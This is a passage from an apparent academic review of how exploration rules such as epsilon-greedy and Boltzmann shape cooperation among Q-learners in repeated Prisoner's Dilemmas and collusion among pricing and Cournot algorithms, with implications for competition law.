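Mutual cooperation is a demanding test when learners explore this much. At ε = 0.2, two learners that never abandoned Pavlov would both cooperate in only about 67% of rounds, because each exploratory move also causes a round of mutual defection. Near the boundary, only one learner defects in a considerable share of rounds. The two learners take the defector's role about equally often in these rounds and earn more on average than from mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating but predicts full cooperation poorly.

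The rule also becomes less accurate for slower learners that explore less. At α = ε = 0.025 the score fell to 0.82, and for one of the two classes the rule found only 64% of the actual cases. Such learners can keep one strategy for so long that even 200 million rounds do not reveal the long-run shares. Grim trigger was practically absent throughout the main simulations, even though it is an equilibrium in many of the games. However, *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022), an earlier attempt to predict cooperation between memory-one learners, found that the switch to cooperative strategies is sharper in games further from the point where grim trigger stops being an equilibrium.

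### Q-learners and people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied Q-learners and people in the same 12 games, with u = 12, v = 25, z = 50 and w equal to 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor γ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95; for people, it was the chance that the game would continue for another round. The researchers recruited 240 participants for the four games with the highest w and γ, and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

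The algorithms used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε decaying to zero. Each pair trained until its strategies had not changed for 100 million rounds or it had played a billion rounds in total. It then played another 1,000 rounds without learning. The table shows the cooperation rate of people minus that of memory-one algorithms, in percentage points. ν is the expected number of times that random exploration alone leads a learner to try each action after each outcome.

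| γ | w = 32, ν = 20 | w = 32, ν = 1,000 | w = 40, ν = 20 | w = 40, ν = 1,000 | w = 48, ν = 20 | w = 48, ν = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 42 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 19 | 59 | 60 | 37 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 36 | 41 | 60 | 23 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 44 | 27 | −2 | 28 | −4 |

At the usual setting of ν = 20, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, although in four the difference could be due to chance. More exploration helped the algorithms only when w and γ were both high. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one made much less difference than the payoffs and the discount factor.

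People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with the highest w and γ, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for 83% to 95% of people's strategies. The algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but mostly learned Pavlov and lose-shift, which people did not use in these games. With more exploration, the algorithms learned Pavlov more often, until it was their most frequent strategy. They learned lose-shift less often, but it did not disappear even when Kasberger and colleagues kept ε from falling below 5%. How often they learned it with w = 48 was one reason they cooperated less at γ = 0.95 than at 0.9.

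The strategies the algorithms learned depended on how they were paired. In the main experiments, each algorithm trained with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within larger groups, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the most common cooperative strategy. People still cooperated more than the algorithms did.

Pavlov is not an equilibrium when w = 32 and γ = 0.95, although Kasberger and colleagues say it is. A player who defects against a Pavlov partner gains 18 at once and loses only 7 in the next round, so by the condition above Pavlov would need a γ above 18/7, which is impossible. This makes it less puzzling than they suggest that, with ν = 1,000, 92% of the algorithms learned to always defect in this game. Grim trigger is an equilibrium here, but one mistake is enough to end its cooperation.

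The games with w = 40 are harder to explain. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary is above 1 there, so always defect should be more stable than Pavlov at every discount factor. Yet at γ = 0.95 and ν = 1,000 the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people. Fading exploration may be the reason, because a pair that reaches Pavlov late in training is unlikely to leave it. If so, much of this cooperation might disappear in learners that never stopped exploring. Alternatively, the boundary may be wrong here, since Meylahn and Schäfer did not test discount factors this high.

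### The exploration rule once learners have memory

All four recent studies use epsilon-greedy exploration. The exploration rate is constant in both papers that Meylahn co-wrote and in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, and it decreases over time in the human comparison and the deep Q-learning runs. None of the studies tests the same memory-one learners with Boltzmann exploration, which Barfuss and Meylahn left for future work. Chica and colleagues' softmax result covers firms with a one-round memory but does not compare the two exploration rules.

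The studies show that epsilon-greedy exploration need not lead to defection when learners have memory. The 2006 result for this rule depends on the fact that a single mistake can end cooperation. Two Pavlov players recover from a single mistake within two rounds, so cooperation ends only if many experiences together change the order of a learner's Q-values. This can be rarer than the changes that end mutual defection, even though the learners explore equally often in both cases.

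The exploration rule may still matter. Meylahn and Schäfer could leave the amount of exploration out of their comparison because it is the same under every strategy. Under the Boltzmann rule, it would depend on the gap between the two actions' Q-values. With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10, γ = 0.8 and T = 0.5, a learner in mutual defection would explore in about 12% of rounds. After mutual cooperation between Pavlov players, the gap is 5.4 and a learner would explore about once in 49,000 rounds.

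Boltzmann exploration should therefore protect Pavlov cooperation even better in this game, provided that both learners have learned Pavlov correctly. But learners that almost always cooperate rarely experience the other three outcomes, so they rarely correct their Q-values for those outcomes. If one learner wrongly prefers to defect after mutual defection, the error can have no effect for tens of thousands of rounds, until the next exploratory defection. The pair may then fail to return to cooperation.

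## Exploration and collusion in quantity and price competition

Cooperation among simulated firms choosing how much to produce prompted the 2006 theorem. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) published the full study in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, with 41 possible quantities instead of two actions and up to six firms in the market. On average, the firms produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, which kept prices high, but usually not as little as a cartel would.

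### Competing in quantities

In Cournot competition, which Augustin Cournot described in 1838, firms decide how much to make, and the price falls as their total output rises. In Waltman and Kaymak's market, a unit costs 4 to make and sells for 40 minus total output. If two firms make 12 units each, the price is 16 and each earns 12 × (16 − 4) = 144. Neither can do better by changing its output alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. A cartel would make 9 units per firm, which raises the price to 22 and each firm's profit to 162. If one firm then cheated by making 13 units, the price would drop to 18, and that firm would earn 182 while its partner earned 126.

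The firms in the main simulations had no memory. According to Waltman, in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the 2011 thesis that reprints the study, they could make any whole number of units from 0 to 40 and started with all Q-values at zero. They explored by the Boltzmann rule, at a temperature of

T = 1000 · 0.99999^t.

This temperature falls to 100 after about 230,000 rounds, to 1 after about 690,000, and to 0.045 when the run ends after a million. Waltman and Kaymak ran each setting 100 times and averaged the last 100 rounds. The table gives the firms' joint output, which would be 18 in a full cartel, whatever the number of firms. The index, calculated from the reported profits, is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the cartel profit.

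| Firms | Nash output | Output, α = 0.05 | Output, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 0.05 | Index, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 21.5 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 22.1 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 22.2 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

At learning rates of 0.25 and 1, the index lay between 0.67 and 0.80. Only very slow learning reduced collusion much. Adding firms did not reduce it by this measure, which is hard to reconcile with laboratory Cournot markets, where, as Waltman and Kaymak acknowledge, two people often collude but groups of three or more usually produce close to the Nash quantity.

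Memory made little difference either. At α = 0.5, the index ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 when the firms could see the previous round's outputs.

### Why the firms hold back

To explain the result, Waltman and Kaymak reduced the market to two firms and two quantities: the Nash quantity of 12 and a lower one, which must be above the cartel's 9. They proved that memoryless Boltzmann learners spend all their time at the lower quantity as the temperature goes to zero, provided that their starting Q-values lie within the range of possible payoffs and that

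(v − u)/(w − u) < α < 1.

If the lower quantity is 10, the payoffs u, v, w and z are 140, 144, 160 and 168, and the learning rate must be above 4/20, or 0.2. At exactly 0.2, one round in which both firms produce 10 raises a firm's Q-value for that quantity from 140 to 144, which equals the Nash profit. A firm with a higher learning rate therefore prefers the lower quantity after both firms try it together once. The 2006 proof covered only α = 1. This result extended it to lower rates, but only for this market.

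The proof again compares one mistake with two. The 2006 inequality, w − v > 2(v − u), always holds here. If each firm makes d units fewer than 12, then

v − u = d² and w − v = 12d − 2d²,

and the inequality reduces to d < 3, which means any quantity above 9. The reason is that 12 is already a firm's best reply to 12, so a small cut by one firm costs it almost nothing. A small cut by both raises the price noticeably. A firm in the Nash equilibrium therefore tries restraint often, and a firm that has found the benefits of joint restraint seldom gives it up.

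At the cartel quantity, both sides of the inequality equal 18, so the theorem does not cover full collusion. The difference between the two sides is largest at d = 1.5, where joint output is 21. In the simulations, two firms with learning rates of 0.25 or more ended up with a joint output between 20.8 and 21.2. The match may be a coincidence, because firms with 41 quantities can move between many outcomes that the two-quantity game lacks.

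Waltman and Kaymak suggest that the same reasoning applies to any number of firms, but do not prove it. If all n firms had to cut output at once to leave the Nash equilibrium, the condition would become w − v > n(v − u). In this market, that holds for every quantity between the Nash and cartel levels, whatever n is, which supports their suggestion. However, the condition concerns only the long run, and it could take a long time for six firms to experiment with lower output simultaneously.

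They also report, without giving figures, that simulated firms with a fixed probability of exploring typically spend most of their time at the Nash quantity.

### Learners that can retaliate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) turned to firms that set prices and can respond to each other. Later researchers have often adopted their design. Two firms sell similar products and choose among 15 prices. Each learner sees both prices from the previous round, so it has 225 states and stores 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95, and exploration is epsilon-greedy, with ε decaying as exp(−βt). Training ends once neither learner's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 rounds. This took about 850,000 rounds at mid-range values of β and the learning rate α.

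These firms scored between 0.70 and 0.90 on the same index. The score fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so adding firms weakened collusion, unlike in the Cournot study.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained learner to cut its price for a single round. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total discounted profits of the firm that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the learners had discovered by trial and error how to punish price cuts.

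The high prices mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. With γ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. In the article's online appendix, Calvano and colleagues report that the index was 0.185 for learners without memory, and that both learners played the Nash equilibrium in 27% of sessions. The grid of 15 prices could account for about 0.12 of either figure, because the index already reaches that level when both firms round the Nash price up to the next price on the grid.

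### Too little exploration?

A firm may also keep its price high because it has never properly learned what undercutting would earn. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raised this possibility after simulating algorithms that operate batteries, buying and selling stored energy using only past prices and payoffs. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. If so, a regulator could restore competition by intervening while the algorithms learn, or by requiring them to learn separately.

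Exploration can mislead a firm if it stops too early, because the firm then keeps an outdated estimate of the value of undercutting. It can also mislead a firm when both firms explore at the same time, which is how Waltman and Kaymak explain the Cournot results.

Calvano and colleagues' results address part of this objection. Their index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and α was low, although taking either too far reduced it. More exploration also brought the learners closer to equilibrium. With about 20 random visits to each combination of situation and price, roughly half the sessions ended with both learners playing best replies, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Settings with harsher punishment also tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. If the firms were just failing to notice that a price cut would be profitable, more exploration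 should have lowered their prices.

In their 2023 paper on genuine and spurious collusion, Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring in a simpler market, where the cheaper firm sells to everyone, a unit costs 1 and buyers pay at most 2. Some learners explored at random. Others didn't, but started with Q-values far above any possible profit, which made them try one price after another. When the learners had no memory, the random explorers almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost, while those with high initial Q-values stopped at much higher prices. The same difference appeared when the learners had memory but almost no concern for the future. Xu and Zhao's theorem for games of this type also predicts competition under random exploration, though only eventually.

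This supports Abada and Lambin on memoryless learners, and Calvano and colleagues on patient learners with memory. The second conclusion is less secure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained algorithms reacted to a forced price increase much as they did to a cut. According to Conjeaud and colleagues' summary, Epivent and Lambin saw learners punish increases even when prices were below the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes increases, so the reaction is compatible with real collusion, but they find it puzzling in trial-and-error learners. Eschenbaum and co-authors report that collusion also tends to break down when a trained learner meets an opponent it did not train with.

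Calvano and colleagues' explanation for the 2008 Cournot results is weaker. In a footnote, they suggest that Waltman and Kaymak lowered the temperature too fast for the firms to learn properly. The footnote gives the starting temperature as 1, but it was 1,000. More importantly, in the two-quantity theorem the firms have unlimited time at each temperature and still restrict output. Slower cooling would therefore not have removed collusion from that game. The firms' estimates are out of date because a Boltzmann learner rarely tries an action that looks much worse, however long it plays.

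### The missing comparison

None of these market studies runs the same learners in the same market under both Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy exploration. The nearest figures for firms without memory come from different studies:

| Study | Firms choose | Exploration | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltman and Kaymak, two firms, α = 0.5 | one of 41 quantities | Boltzmann, fading | 0.74 |
| Calvano and colleagues (2020), two firms, α = 0.25 | one of 15 prices | epsilon-greedy, fading | 0.185 |

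The difference is in the direction that the 2006 theorems suggest, but not all of it can be credited to the exploration rule, because the learners also faced different payoffs and stopped exploring at different speeds. The second study's learners settled after only about 5,000 rounds, compared with a million rounds of play in the first. The best evidence on exploration rules within a single game is still the 2006 simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the contrast depended on the learning rate. Repeating the Cournot study with epsilon-greedy firms would take little computation and would show how much of the 0.74 depends on the Boltzmann rule.

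### Firms that change prices at different times

In nearly all of these models, all firms choose at the same time. Real sellers change prices when stock runs low or a surge of visitors reaches their website, so Conjeaud and colleagues let each firm update at random times. Whenever one firm updates, the other also updates with probability q, so they always move together at q = 1 and never at q = 0.

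In Conjeaud and colleagues' study, memoryless firms used epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate, with α = 0.1 and 20 prices. At any given ε, the collusion index rose with q, and at q = 0 it was about as low as under competition. The price grid allows a Nash equilibrium with an index of 0.043, so they treat anything below that as competitive. Raising ε at first reduced the index, as Banchio and Mantegazza's work predicts, but at high rates of exploration the index rose again. By then the firms had no learned preference for high prices and charged them only because they so often chose at random.

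Memoryless firms return to high prices by switching together, which staggered updates prevent. If only one firm can update, it raises its price while its rival's price is still low, earns little, and learns that high prices are unprofitable. Conjeaud and colleagues demonstrated this with two prices and ε = 0.2. They let the firms update together for 100,000 rounds, during which the firms alternated between cooperation and defection, and then staggered the updates. In the run they show, the Q-values fell and the firms ended up defecting most of the time.

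Firms with memory colluded strongly even at q = 0 if they saw the rival's current price. If they saw only its average price since their own last update, they needed a high q to collude, and at q = 0 they earned barely more than firms choosing at random. The researchers also forced price cuts and compared how trained and untrained algorithms reacted. They found clear signs of learned punishment at every q when firms saw the current price, but hardly any at low q when firms saw only the average. These results rest on ten runs per setting.

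Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, found that in Cournot markets, too, what algorithms observe affects what they learn. If actor-critic learners observe only the last price, payoffs alone determine whether they can learn the Nash equilibrium. With certain richer information, they never learn it and may learn to collude instead.

Conjeaud and colleagues use petrol stations to argue that rules requiring simultaneous price changes help algorithms collude. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change prices once a day, all at the same time, and most academic studies associate the scheme with higher prices. Germany publishes stations' prices without synchronising them, and competition there increased. Both schemes inform drivers, but only the Australian one makes stations move simultaneously. Repeated auctions also have simultaneous moves by design.

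### Designers who choose how their algorithms explore

Researchers usually give both firms the same settings. Competing firms would choose their own, and a firm might gain by exploring more or less than its rival. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies a game in which two players each pick a constant ε for a memoryless epsilon-greedy learner and receive that learner's long-run average payoff. The one-shot game can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction or a pricing game. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this design game, both players earn strictly more than in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

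The proof depends on what a player can earn by choosing ε = 0. Such a learner cooperates only while it benefits from doing so, and settles on defection once its partner has exploited it. With the conventional payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and a partner with ε = 0.1, both learners end up preferring defection, but the partner still cooperates at random in 5% of rounds. The learner that never explores earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20, and its partner earns 0.95. If neither explores, some cooperation can survive, and both earn more than 1 on average. A player can therefore always earn more than the Nash payoff of 1, so no pair of choices that leaves either player at or below it can be an equilibrium.

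Conjeaud calls all these equilibria collusive, but the theorem's threshold for collusion is low. Two learners that both prefer defection and explore half the time would earn about 1.69 each, only because they cooperate by accident in a quarter of rounds, though that pair is not in equilibrium. The simulations are more informative because they show real phases of mutual cooperation. They also show an incentive to explore more than the rival. A learner that explores more discovers sooner that defection is more profitable, and gains while its partner is still cooperating. Both players therefore explore more than would be best for them jointly, which reduces collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

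In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let designers choose the learning rate and discount factor as well. Each parameter could take ten values, so each designer had 1,000 possible learners, and the researchers simulated each of the million pairings 40 times. The firms charged a whole number from 0 to 6 and saw each other's previous price. Their total sales were 6 minus the lower price. If both charged 3, the monopoly price, each earned 4.5. If both charged 1, each earned 2.5, and neither could gain by changing its price alone. The designers' payoff was the average profit over all 40,000 rounds, so any profit lost during exploration lowered it.

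This game had a single equilibrium in pure strategies, in which both designers chose the same settings and prices fluctuated only slightly above the competitive level. Some of the pairings that were best for the two firms jointly were strongly collusive, but each of these combined two different learners, and at least one designer could have gained by changing its learner. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive algorithms need someone to tune them together, which they call orchestration. They worry especially about online platforms that supply pricing algorithms to the sellers competing on them.

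The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest. In both, payoffs stay above the competitive level when designers compete, though only slightly in one of them. Conjeaud's designers ignore payoffs lost during learning, while those of Carissimo and colleagues count them from the first round. Neither study lets designers choose a Boltzmann learner, which is a considerable gap because such a learner could stop exploring while cooperation is profitable and resume when it is not.

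### Whether high prices are enough

Waltman and Kaymak use "collusion" in a weak sense, while Calvano and colleagues insist on a strong sense that requires punishment. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms in the 2008 study colluded without memory, when punishment was impossible, and even restricted output more than firms with memory. To them, this suggests a failure to learn. But the comparison is less clear than they imply, because at α = 0.5, patient firms with memory produced more than memoryless firms in markets of four and five firms but less in markets of two and six.

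They use the narrow definition mainly because competition authorities need not worry about an algorithm that overlooks easy profits. Such an algorithm should not last, because its owner will replace it or a rival will exploit it. High prices that rest on near-optimal strategies, however, will not fall on their own. *Collusion by mistake* gives this argument some support by finding that more sophisticated algorithms can exploit simple Q-learners.

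But owners judge software by what it earns. In the Cournot study, two memoryless firms made about 157 each, compared with 144 in the Nash equilibrium, so neither owner would have had an obvious reason to complain. Smarter software might earn more for a while, but the rival might then stop holding back its output. Customers pay the same high price whether or not a threat of punishment sustains it. The narrow definition is also hard to apply because researchers disagree about whether a trained algorithm's price cuts are punishment.

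Competition law prohibits collusion only when there is an explicit agreement. Carissimo and colleagues quote a 1988 decision of a US appeals court, which did not consider high prices without an agreement desirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". Under this test, owners are equally safe from prosecution whether their algorithms learn to punish or merely fail to undercut, unless the owners agreed to use them that way. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel note that the prospect of collusion that escapes the existing ban has prompted several proposals to change the law.

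The definition matters most for the choice of remedy. Some legal scholars would forbid algorithms to base their prices on rivals' past prices. That would prevent punishment but not affect a memoryless learner. Staggered price changes and more thorough exploration work against memoryless collusion, but firms that see each other's current prices can collude despite staggering. A court that looked only at prices could catch both kinds of collusion, but it would need to know the competitive price, and it might punish a firm for software that had learned badly. Carissimo and colleagues propose asking whether each firm tuned its algorithm for its own benefit or someone tuned them jointly. This test would cover platforms, but probably not two firms that had independently bought the same Boltzmann learner.
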